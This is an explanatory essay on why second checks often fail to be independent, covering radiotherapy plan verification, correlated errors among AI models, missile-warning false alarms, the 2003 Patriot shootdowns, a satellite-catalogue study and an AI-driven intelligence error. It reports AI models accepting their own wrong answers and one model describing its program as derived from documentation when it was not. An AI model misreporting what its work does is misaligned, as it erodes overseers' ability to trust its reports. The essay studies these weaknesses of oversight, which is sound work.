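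Machine learning now supplies some of the inputs to radiotherapy plans. *Evaluating intra‐fraction motion and its dosimetric impact in ethos online adaptive radiotherapy* describes prostate treatments in which deep-learning software outlines the organs on a scan taken just before treatment. A physician reviews the outlines, the system produces a new plan, and a separate program checks it. In *Integration of AI-Based Synthetic CT Generation and Auto-Segmentation for CBCT-Guided Adaptive Radiotherapy*, AI also generated the CT image used for planning, and plans revised on that image had to pass an independent dose calculation.

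The fastest second calculations multiply a few standard factors. *Automatic, machine‐agnostic, convolution‐based beam, and fluence modeling* explains that they are less accurate near the edges of the beam and where tissue density varies. Monte Carlo programs, which simulate the paths of many individual particles, are much more accurate in such tissue and have become much faster. Speed matters when the patient is already on the treatment table, because there is no time to test the plan by measurement.

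In *Sensitivity and specificity of secondary dose calculation*, Wegener, Abu Rashed and colleagues (2023) took 30 radiotherapy plans for head and neck cancer and created 30 faulty versions. For example, they entered wrong tissue densities, chose the wrong beam energy, or slightly distorted the software's description of the beam. Each fault changed the dose to a target or organ by at least 2%. They checked the plans with a Monte Carlo program and with the older method of firing the beams at a phantom, a test object containing radiation detectors.

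| Check | Faulty plans missed (of 30) | Good plans flagged (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculation, comparing the whole dose map | 16 | 1 |
| Recalculation, comparing the dose to the target | 4 | 9 |
| Measurement in a phantom | 7 | 9 |

The first two rows use the same recalculation, so how physicists compare the two results can matter as much as whether the second is independent. The first comparison counts the points at which the two dose maps roughly agree, and a plan can pass it despite an important error in the target.

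The recalculation and the phantom test also missed partly different faults. Physicists copy the plan onto the phantom's geometry, so a phantom measurement cannot reveal a wrong density in the patient's scan. Comparing target doses missed only subtle errors in the beam description, a type the phantom test sometimes missed too. If a plan had to pass both this comparison and the phantom test, at most 4 of the 30 faulty plans would pass, but as many as 18 of the 30 good ones would need review.

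Kry, in *Independent recalculation outperforms traditional measurement-based IMRT QA methods in detecting unacceptable plans*, found a much larger difference between the two methods. He examined 337 cases in which clinics had irradiated a phantom supplied by an external auditor. Only 18 cases had failed, of which recalculation identified 13 (72%) and the clinics' own measurement-based checks identified 1 (6%). The two studies' results may differ partly because Wegener and colleagues chose the best threshold for each method, while Kry's figures use common clinical criteria.

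Even a good recalculation may share inputs with the plan. *Commissioning of the Mobius3D independent dose verification system for TomoTherapy* warns that the planning and recalculation programs generally need the same beam measurements, so a measurement error can affect both. The recalculation program that Wegener and colleagues tested also takes the outlines of the tumour and organs from the plan. If deep-learning software outlines the prostate in the wrong place and the physician doesn't notice, both programs can agree on a dose to the wrong tissue. The recalculation checks how the planning system used the outlines, but not the outlines themselves, which depend on the physician's review. It also cannot show whether the treatment machine will deliver the plan correctly.

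### A conventional program on the same data

A conventional program applies written rules to the data the model analysed. It might compare a vibration level with a fixed limit, and when it raises an alarm, the operator can see which rule was broken. It can also flag data that may be unusable, such as a sensor value that has not changed at all for an hour or a reading older than the model assumes, but it cannot recognise a false reading that looks normal.

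Two programs can sometimes expose an error because they interpret the same instruction differently. Some of the faults in the radiotherapy test came from an option in the planning system that assigns a density to everything outside a selected structure. The second program ignored this option and applied the density inside the structure, so the two results differed sharply. A plan that used the option correctly could produce the same disagreement, causing a false alarm.

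### A second machine-learning model

A second model is inexpensive to run and produces a result in seconds, but it may repeat the first one's errors. Most large studies of how often this happens are on language models.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even after the study allowed for shared companies and designs.

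Accurate models agree often even if their errors are independent. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measured similarity as

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

On the measure used by Goel and colleagues, 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and a positive result means they agree more often. The measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. By this measure too, models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. When models graded other models' answers without an answer key, they gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy.

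Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted the correlation into an equivalent number of independent votes:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If n models make errors with an average correlation of r, they are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent votes. When nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. That made them equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the total above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

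Human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on Kohli's three datasets. The comparison favours people, because the majority view of 100 annotators counted as the correct answer. But Kohli found that differences in difficulty, judged by how much people disagreed, explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall from independent voting. The models therefore shared many mistakes that difficulty for people does not explain. This gives some support to Ghanem's view that a person's errors overlap less with a model's than another model's errors do.

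Choosing a model from another developer may help only a little. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested pairs of models on true and false statements, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The correlation between errors was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Correlation accounted for only about half of these joint errors, and the rest followed from the models' individual error rates. A more accurate second model can therefore help more than a less similar one.

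Contradictions can reveal some errors that two models share, even when the right answers are unknown. If both models accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, they share at least one error. Gorbett and colleagues found that up to 37% of the statements two models both accepted in their ordinary outputs were false. Contradictions alone showed that at least 11% were. This check misses a shared error if both models reject the true statement and accept the false one, because their answers are then consistent.

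A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of multiple-choice questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Models also make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models from different companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

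Sharma and colleagues found shared errors in medicine too. They gave 32 cases, most of which included X-rays or other scans, to seven AI products, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. All seven failed on 11 cases, but their individual failure rates would predict about 6 if the failures were independent. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the products chose the same wrong option. Clinicians had picked cases they expected to defeat pattern matching, so these failure rates don't apply to routine patients. But physicians are most likely to want a second opinion on difficult cases.

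According to *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), current reporting standards for clinical AI do not appear to require anyone to measure how often clinicians and a model fail on the same patients.

### Explanations and confidence scores

An explanation of a model's output is not a second source of evidence, because software computes it from the same model and the same input. If someone files an X-ray under the wrong patient's name, a heat map may correctly mark a collapsed lung in the image even though the patient being treated does not have one.

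Explanations can still help developers find faults in a model. In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022) used explanations to help assess a system that advises when to take patients off a ventilator. They concluded that explanations are valuable evidence but cannot establish safety by themselves. In *Artificial intelligence explainability*, McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) note that many explanations only approximate how the model works, and that presenting them as more complete than they are creates unjustified trust.

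A confidence score can help people decide which cases to check first, but it will not flag a confident error. Shu, Chiu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring*, looked for such errors in chest X-ray models by measuring how much the analysis changed when the image was altered. On the images where it changed most, the models' detection rate for abnormalities was 20 to 30 percentage points lower, despite high confidence. A hospital could send those images to a physician, who would still need evidence to decide whether the model was right.

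Asking a model to check its own answer provides little independent evidence. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verification Mirage* on six models that answer questions about medical images. The models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. When a model answered again without seeing its first attempt, it repeated the error or made a compatible one 79% of the time.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help people reject wrong answers. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients who had acute respiratory failure, using written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. A reasonably accurate model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. Models that were deliberately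 biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. That difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment gives little reason to expect heat maps to protect clinicians from a biased model.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that whether an explanation reduces overreliance depends on how much effort it saves. In their experiments, people looked for the exit of a maze with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. In difficult mazes, highlighting the AI's proposed route made people less likely to accept a wrong answer, because they could follow the line and see whether it crossed a wall. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations help when they let people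 verify an answer, but most do not.

These findings are compatible with Jabbour's. A heat map shows where a model found signs of pneumonia, but the clinician still has to interpret the X-ray, which is most of the original task. In the maze task, the person can see the walls directly, so the evidence against a wrong route comes from the maze, and the explanation only shows where to look.

Jin and colleagues applied a similar idea to medical images. They had a model answer a question about an image twice, the second time without seeing its first answer, and then identify a visible feature that would distinguish the two answers. A fresh copy of the model looked for that feature without knowing either answer. In an initial test, this caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the model had previously accepted, but also overturned 12.1% of the correct ones. Because the copy was the same model, it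 could repeat the original's visual errors. A physician who looked for the feature without knowing the model's answer would provide more independent evidence, although the physician and the model would still depend on the same image.

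## Confirming an alarm within minutes: missile warning and air defence

A nuclear missile fired from another continent lands in about half an hour, so warning officers have no time to arrange a new measurement, as a physician can by ordering a CT scan after a doubtful X-ray. Their second channel has to be running before the alarm comes. The United States watches for missiles with two kinds of sensor that detect different physical effects, a practice known as dual phenomenology.

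### Two sensors and half an hour

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the US Senate, describes how a missile attack is detected and confirmed. Soon after launch, infrared satellites detect the heat of the burning rocket motor, and the system compares it with the signatures of known Soviet missiles. Minutes later, ground radars pick up an echo from the missile. Officers at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America, compare the radar tracks with the satellite detections. If the attack is real, the two should match in number, place and time.

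Something that causes a false alarm on a satellite will usually not cause one on radar, and vice versa. Sunlight on a cloud can look like a missile plume in satellite images but does not produce a radar track. Space debris can look like a missile on radar, as an old rocket body falling out of orbit did on 3 October 1979, but it has no burning motor for a satellite to detect.

Doubtful detections are common because the satellites have to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch. Duty officers at four command posts first discuss the data in a "missile display conference". Meanwhile, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985), NORAD's command director contacts the sensor sites directly. A "threat assessment conference" brings in senior commanders, and a "missile attack conference" brings in the president. Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine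 display conferences and 147 more about detections that might have threatened North America. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors, lists five threat assessment conferences in the same period. As of October 1980, nobody had called a missile attack conference.

During the Cold War, satellites gave roughly 25 to 30 minutes of warning of an attack by land-based missiles, and the northern radars gave about 15, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). A 1975 RAND study, summarised by the National Security Archive (2019), estimated that US Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president decided to launch them.

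| Minutes after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | Satellites report the plume |
| About 15 | Ground radar can confirm the missile |
| About 23 | Last chance to order land-based US missiles into the air before impact |
| About 30 | Impact |

Radar confirmation therefore leaves about eight minutes before the last useful launch order. Officials in 1979 assumed that the president would need three to seven minutes to decide, so the officers would have one to five minutes to compare the sensors, confer and brief the president. A missile on a shorter path may arrive in eight minutes (Sankaran, 2019, *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*). The last useful order would then come about one minute after the missile's launch, probably before any radar could confirm the attack. Flight times have not lengthened since 1979. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) gives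 15 to 30 minutes of warning for intercontinental attacks and only minutes for some submarine-launched or hypersonic ones.

The 23-minute deadline applies only if the president wants to launch the land-based missiles before enemy warheads can destroy them. A critique from inside the Carter administration accepted that a president could decide within minutes but argued that policy should not require it. The United States deliberately keeps its intentions unclear. A government prepared to wait could also use sensors that detect nuclear explosions. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* argues that only the flash at the end of a missile's track, when the first warhead explodes, shows unambiguously that an attack is nuclear.

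Some responses can begin before both sensors confirm an attack. Bomber crews can start their engines after a single warning and shut them down again, but nobody can recall a missile. Commanders can therefore accept many false alarms when the response is to start engines, but almost none when it is to launch missiles. Even reversible steps carry some risk, because Soviet officers might have seen American bombers preparing to take off and thought an attack was starting. When journalists asked in 1980 whether this could set off a chain reaction, a US defence official would not rule it out.

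Requiring both sensors to agree also increases misses, as with any pair of checks. *Bolt Out of the Blue* describes this problem in the system for detecting nuclear explosions, where software may wait for several sensors to agree before issuing a report. Insiders call it "the silent sensor syndrome".

### What exposed the false alarms

In four well-known false alarms, officers reached the right answer in different ways. Two of the alarms came from faulty data inside NORAD's computers, one from sunlight that a satellite system registered as a missile launch, and one from a real rocket launched for a peaceful purpose.

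| Alarm | What the warning showed | Sensor evidence against it | Judgment about what an attack would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, November 1979 | A mass Soviet attack | Other sensors reported no launches | Officers noticed anomalies, and political tension was low |
| NORAD, June 1980 | Changing numbers of missiles | Sensors reported no launches | The numbers followed no logical pattern |
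| Soviet Union, September 1983 | Five US missiles | Ground radars showed no attack, but they might not have seen one yet | Five missiles were too few for a first strike |
| Russia, January 1995 | One rocket from the direction of Norway | Further tracking showed it heading away from Russia | A single missile did not rule out an attack |

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other command posts showed a large Soviet attack. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. Press reports blamed a technician who had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls this account a distortion, because NORAD was testing software that simulated an attack and the simulated data somehow reached the live warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the precise failure.

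Robert Gates, then a White House aide and later director of the CIA, retold the story as he heard it from the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. An assistant telephoned Brzezinski to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to wake the president, the assistant called a third time to say that other warning systems had reported no launches.

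Accounts differ on which evidence showed the alarm was false. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* credits the radar sites, while another page from the same organisation credits the satellites. An official account published by the National Security Archive cites the threat assessment conference and "many quickly identifiable anomalies", and puts the time taken at less than six minutes. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* to NATO gives the same time.

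The timeline suggests that the satellites provided the stronger evidence, at least for missiles launched from Soviet territory. A satellite should detect a plume almost at once, so the lack of any satellite detection after six minutes counts heavily against an attack. The northern radars would probably not detect such missiles for several more minutes, so the absence of radar detections would prove little. It would count for more if the simulation showed missiles launched from nearby submarines or already well into their flight.

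The second NORAD failure began at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980. A display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the US bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles, then more 18 seconds later. The duty officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty controller still sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. A little later, the Pentagon's command post received a different warning.

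NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check the lines, using the same format as a real warning but with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip in the communications equipment randomly replaced some of those zeros with twos. NORAD's staff could not see what the equipment was sending.

Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts recognised the data as false within minutes, for three reasons. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon could check the sensors because they received data from the satellites and coastal radars directly, as well as through NORAD. If every reading had passed through NORAD's equipment, the chip that caused the false warning could also have corrupted the sensor data used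 to reject it.

That protection was incomplete because the radars that watched for land-based Soviet missiles sent their data only to NORAD. The other command posts could check a warning of such an attack directly against satellite data, but not against data from those radars. Two physically different sensors can become less independent when their data pass through one computer.

After the 1979 failure, NORAD built a separate site for testing software. After the 1980 incidents, it gave its staff a display of outgoing messages and stopped using the attack format for line tests. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare the direct sensor data with NORAD's before alerting the bombers. Hart and Goldwater still wondered whether the officers could have recognised a real attack if false data had come first.

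### When judgment has to stand in for a sensor

In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five American missiles with what Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, later called "the highest degree of certainty". Petrov could not use the satellite record to reject the alarm, because the satellites were its source. He judged the alarm false partly because he thought nobody would start a war with only five missiles. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, adds that Petrov knew the system was new and relatively untested. It had mistaken unusual sunlight passing through clouds for missiles. In a 1999 interview with the Washington Post, Petrov said he had also relied on Soviet ground radars, which showed no sign of an attack. Those radars would not have detected real missiles until some minutes after the satellites did, so the lack of a radar detection was weak evidence that early.

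Petrov's first reason works like a likelihood ratio. If a real American attack would almost certainly involve hundreds of missiles, a faulty system is much more likely than a real attack to produce a report of five. But the strength of that evidence depends on a guess about the enemy's plan. The 1979 simulation showed 2,200 missiles, so the same test would not have exposed it as a false alarm. Petrov also said he did not want to be responsible for a third world war. That was a reason for caution but not evidence about the alarm, since it would have applied equally to a real one.

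Judgment of this kind can also lead people to dismiss a real attack. On the morning of 7 December 1941, two American radar operators in Hawaii saw a large group of aircraft 137 miles away. One of them tested the equipment for faults and found none. Headquarters told them the aircraft were friendly bombers, and within minutes Japanese aircraft attacked Pearl Harbor. *Bolt Out of the Blue* argues that officers who assess warnings and consider a surprise attack implausible may find harmless explanations for a real one, and that an enemy could supply those explanations.

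The 1995 alarm was different because it came from a real rocket. Scientists had launched it from Norway on 25 January to study the northern lights, and to Russian radar operators its flight at first resembled that of an American submarine-launched missile. Even a lone missile was alarming, because an attacker might explode one at high altitude to blind the radars before the main strike. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin. Norway had notified Russia of the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. After several minutes, further tracking showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

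A satellite that detected the Norwegian rocket's plume would have correctly confirmed the radar reading, but it would not have shown that the launch was harmless. NORAD faced a similar problem in March 1980, when Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise and one appeared to be on a path that could reach the United States. Dual phenomenology tests whether a missile is in flight, but whether the missile is part of an attack depends on its path and on who launched it. In 1995, a telephone call to the radar crew before the launch could have told them who was launching the rocket.

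### The Patriot shootdowns

Air defence crews can have as little as a minute to confirm or reject an alarm. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which fire missiles at aircraft and other missiles, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

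Patriot crews had a second way to recognise friendly aircraft, a coded radio challenge that the battery transmits and a device on the aircraft answers. The British board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the aircraft had not answered, most probably because its device had lost power without warning to the aircrew. The battery had also not loaded the codes for one of the identification modes.

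A correct answer is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is weak evidence that it is hostile. Suppose 1 in 50 friendly aircraft fails to answer, and a battery sees 1,000 friendly aircraft for every enemy missile. The battery will then see 20 silent friendly aircraft for every missile. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the campaign, so even a rare failure was likely to occur somewhere.

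Other units could have given the battery a wider picture of the airspace, but its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. Its crew reached headquarters through a radio relay at another battery. With both channels failing, the crew had little information beyond the track and classification from their own radar and software.

The crew had about one minute to decide. The board found that the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad, and that the Army had trained crews to react quickly and trust the system. It also thought that if the crew had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, the crew might not have survived the wait.

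A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached similar conclusions about the Patriot system as a whole. It criticised the system's poorly performing identification equipment, weak links to other sensors, and largely automatic operating style. Messmer cites the shootdowns as errors that happened despite human involvement. In June 1980, the officers at Strategic Air Command could check a separate sensor feed and telephone NORAD. The Patriot operators were also in a position to judge an alarm, but had much less evidence to use.

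### China's warning system

China now has both types of sensor that dual phenomenology needs, infrared satellites and large radars. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, cite a Pentagon assessment that China operates them so that it can strike back before an attacker's warheads explode. They conclude that China probably does not require both to confirm an attack before it responds. They think China is more interested in reducing false alarms through better technology than through rules that would slow its response.

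Richter and Tom's evidence comes from published Chinese writing. Researchers linked to the military have proposed combining several radar scans, identifying what causes false alarms in infrared satellites, and using machine learning to merge data from different sensors. Official strategy texts emphasise speed. A 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that the writers worried mainly about misses. Some Chinese experts do discuss false alarms, and one, writing in the army's newspaper, cited the 1980 and 1983 incidents as a warning against automated retaliation. Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to maintain such automation.

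Richter and Tom acknowledge that secrecy makes high confidence impossible. They list signs that would suggest China does require two confirmations, such as separate assessments for each type of sensor, merged results used only as advice, or more discussion of false alarms by political leaders. They found few of these signs in Chinese journals and public discussion. This is fairly weak evidence, because a government with such a rule might well keep it secret, and engineering papers would propose technical remedies whether or not the rule existed. The papers are better evidence of what Chinese researchers want to build than of what officers must do before a launch.

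### Machine learning as a second channel or a merged one

Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, expect that the United States will also use AI to merge data from several sensors, both to reduce false alarms and to confirm threats faster. They infer this from official statements, since much of the system is classified. They say the present US rule requires detection by at least two independent sensor systems before an alert. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in 2025 that AI would speed up human decisions but that people would remain involved in every critical step. As of January 2026, according to Hays, the United States had not explicitly decided to put AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command.

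The strongest argument for using AI here is that it could give people more time. Messmer suggests that faster analysis could give leaders longer to think and to calm a crisis. Hays adds that clearer warning data could allow longer conferences with more decision-makers. A program that recognised harmless debris or a reflection in seconds would leave more of the half-hour for cases still in doubt.

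Sankaran proposed a more specific use in 2019, an algorithm that would search for evidence that an alarm is false. He wanted it to examine the alarm from several perspectives instead of only repeating the technical analysis, and to learn from past failures of warning systems. Such a program could report that two command posts were receiving different numbers, or that the sun was at an angle likely to produce reflections. Officers could check these findings themselves, so they would be more useful than only a probability that the attack was real.

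However, past failures provide little training data. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, note that developers would have to simulate most of the data on warning-system failures, and do so carefully. Messmer makes a similar point about nuclear crises, which are rare and depend heavily on their political context. An algorithm trained on the chip fault of 1980 might recognise another random pattern of twos but miss a new kind of fault. It could also misclassify a real attack that resembled an old false alarm.

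Merging the sensor streams can reduce the effect of noise in any one sensor and keep the system working if a sensor fails, as Richter and Tom explain. But officers who see only the merged verdict may be unable to tell which sensors support it. Under time pressure, they may rely on a high-confidence verdict instead of waiting for two physically different systems to agree.

Suppose the satellite and radar systems each report a false attack on one day in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will do so on the same day only once in a million days. Suppose also that a single model analyses data from both systems and reports a false attack on one day in 10,000. It would look like an improvement when tested against either system alone, because it would produce a tenth as many false alarms. But it would produce a hundred times as many as a rule that raised an alarm only when both systems reported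 an attack on the same day.

The timing of the sensors makes this worse, because in the first minutes of an attack by land-based missiles, the radars detect nothing whether the attack is real or not. A model built for speed could reach high confidence from the satellite data alone, and officers might act before radar data could contradict it. Hays warns that using automation to speed up warning could bypass the sensors needed to corroborate a first report, and recommends putting resilience and redundancy ahead of speed.

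Machine learning can keep the channels separate. Richter and Tom describe "dual algorithms", in which each program assesses data from one type of sensor and officers compare the results. A program like the one Sankaran proposed could run beside them, as long as officers could still see the separate readings. The two sensor programs would also need testing for shared errors, because developers might train both on the same simulated attacks.

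## Checks that share a source with the model or never test its claim

Two checks can agree only because both depend on the same mistake. Such failures are usually hard to reconstruct because organisations seldom publish the software and data behind their errors. In *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent*, Rovai (2026) published the software and data behind an error in his own work on satellite catalogues. Nobody's safety depended on those catalogues, but the study shows in full how a check can fail this way.

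### Two programs with the same definitions

CelesTrak's satellite catalogue and the General Catalog of Artificial Space Objects (GCAT) each list about 70,000 objects that people have launched into space. Rovai counted contradictions between the two catalogues, such as an object that one lists as still in orbit and the other as gone. To catch programming errors, he calculated each of seven counts twice. One program read the catalogue files directly, and another, in a different language, queried a database of 2.3 million facts built from those files. The software would have reported a failure if any pair had differed. All seven pairs matched and Rovai published the results, but three of the counts were wrong.

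| What Rovai counted | Published | First correction | Later value | Cause of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in orbit in one catalogue and gone in the other | 932 | 261 | 220 | Misread status codes |
| Objects missing from GCAT | 900 | 622 | 622 | One GCAT file never downloaded |
| Lost objects that CelesTrak does not mark as lost | 1,104 | 1,094 | 1,094 | CelesTrak had marked ten of them |

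The largest error came from misreading GCAT's status codes. GCAT divides an object's history into phases and gives each phase a code for the event that ended it. Rovai had listed the codes he took to mean an object was gone, and his software treated every other code as meaning it was still in orbit. GCAT's record for the Gemini 8 spacecraft ends with its docking with another vehicle, while CelesTrak records its landing. Both catalogues are right, but the software counted a disagreement. Docking and attachment codes accounted for 500 of the 932 supposed disagreements.

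Rovai's two programs imported the same list of codes, so no input could have made them interpret a code differently, whereas Knight and Leveson's students could at least have read their shared specification in different ways. Rovai's programs also loaded the same catalogue files, so neither could detect that one was missing. Comparing the programs tested whether each had carried out Rovai's instructions correctly, and both had.

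Another check used a validation tool that selected the same entries from the same database, so its total would have matched the counts however wrong they were. The tool found 3,564 problems, exactly the sum of six of the seven counts, and Rovai took this as corroboration at the time.

### What exposed the error, and why the correction was wrong too

No check had failed, but Rovai went back to the data because the results "felt thin". He had inferred the meaning of the codes from the data, so he now read GCAT's page of definitions. He also broke down a group of 769 disagreements that he had published as unexplained, and found hundreds of cases in which a code for joining another object was paired with a landing. For the count of lost objects, he had assumed that CelesTrak had no way to mark an object as lost, but he checked and found that it did.

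These steps reduced the 932 disagreements to 261, but Rovai had now classified every explosion and collision as the end of an object. Under GCAT's definitions, an exploded object continues as a piece of debris, and a collision destroys an object only if no later phase follows. The files he had used contain only one record per object. Later phases are in a separate event catalogue, listed on the same GCAT index page. When Rovai added that catalogue, 42 of the 261 disagreements disappeared and one new one appeared, leaving 220. For 40 of the 42, both catalogues listed the object as in orbit. These included the satellites Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251, which collided in 2009 and whose catalogue entries now refer to debris.

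Before he discovered this second error, Rovai had turned his three ways of finding the first one into automatic checks. The second error was therefore a fair, if single, test of them:

- A check for codes without a category found none, because explosions and collisions now had one, although it was the wrong one.
- A check for files he had not downloaded covered only the main catalogues, so it did not flag the event catalogue.
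- A breakdown of the disagreements did list 44 exploded or collided objects that CelesTrak had in orbit, but Rovai had read that table as confirmation of his correction.

The last of these is the most worrying for anyone designing a check, because the person looking for errors had the evidence on the page and misread it. Rovai doesn't treat 220 as final either. A second method, using another GCAT file, gave 219 objects, 208 of which were also in the first count.

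### Asking a model for an independent check

Organisations increasingly have AI models write their software, and may ask a model to write the check as well. Rovai tested this by giving three of Anthropic's Claude models the faulty code and asking each for a second way to calculate the count. He worded the request in five ways. Some versions asked for an "independent" calculation, some also forbade the model to reuse code, and some included GCAT's own definitions of the codes. Each model answered each version five times, producing 75 programs.

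Of the 75 programs, 72 returned the wrong number, 932. Supplying the definitions made almost no difference, since 29 of the 30 programs written with them also returned 932. One model's answer correctly stated that an exploded object continues as debris and that a collided one may survive, but its program grouped both with docked spacecraft and made the same faulty comparison as the original code. Another model's program also returned 932, although its description said it derived the codes' meaning directly from the documentation.

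Only one of the three exceptions would have exposed the defect, because it stopped and listed the codes that nobody had classified. Another stopped because of undocumented codes elsewhere in the data, and the third returned zero because it could not read the file properly.

This was one task with models from one company. The models could not search for other files, and none of the prompts included the event catalogue needed to settle questions about the explosions and collisions. The result doesn't establish how often models repeat a defect in general, but it does show that asking for independence, even with a ban on shared code, doesn't guarantee it. A reviewer who saw new variable names and comments citing the documentation could easily have accepted these programs as separate checks.

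### The Chinese ship

A similar failure nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in spring 2026, during the US war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An intelligence report had identified the ship's cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme.

Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, describes how an analyst at a special operations command queried a chatbot using intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in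 the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered the chatbot's mistake and stopped the operation.

The second use of AI changed how the claim looked without adding evidence for it. Officers who receive a standard report can reasonably expect that an analyst has weighed the sources, and the familiar layout apparently made a chatbot's answer look like an analyst's work. The layout would have been the same whatever the ship was carrying, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not have changed anyone's estimate. The number of commands that received the report was equally uninformative, because they all had copies of one analysis.

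Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating (2026) in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while knowing less about its sources.

Before the report circulated, a second analyst could have read the intelligence about the manifest without seeing the chatbot's answer and written down what the cargo appeared to be. This check would probably have exposed the misidentification, as the officials' later review did, but not a false manifest, because the second analyst and the chatbot would have relied on the same document. To detect a false manifest, the military would have needed evidence from another source, such as records from the port where the ship loaded.

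Boarding the ship would have been the most independent check, since sailors could have opened the containers. But boarding was also the action that might have started a conflict with China, and a direct inspection is of little use as a safeguard when it carries the same risk as acting on the alarm.

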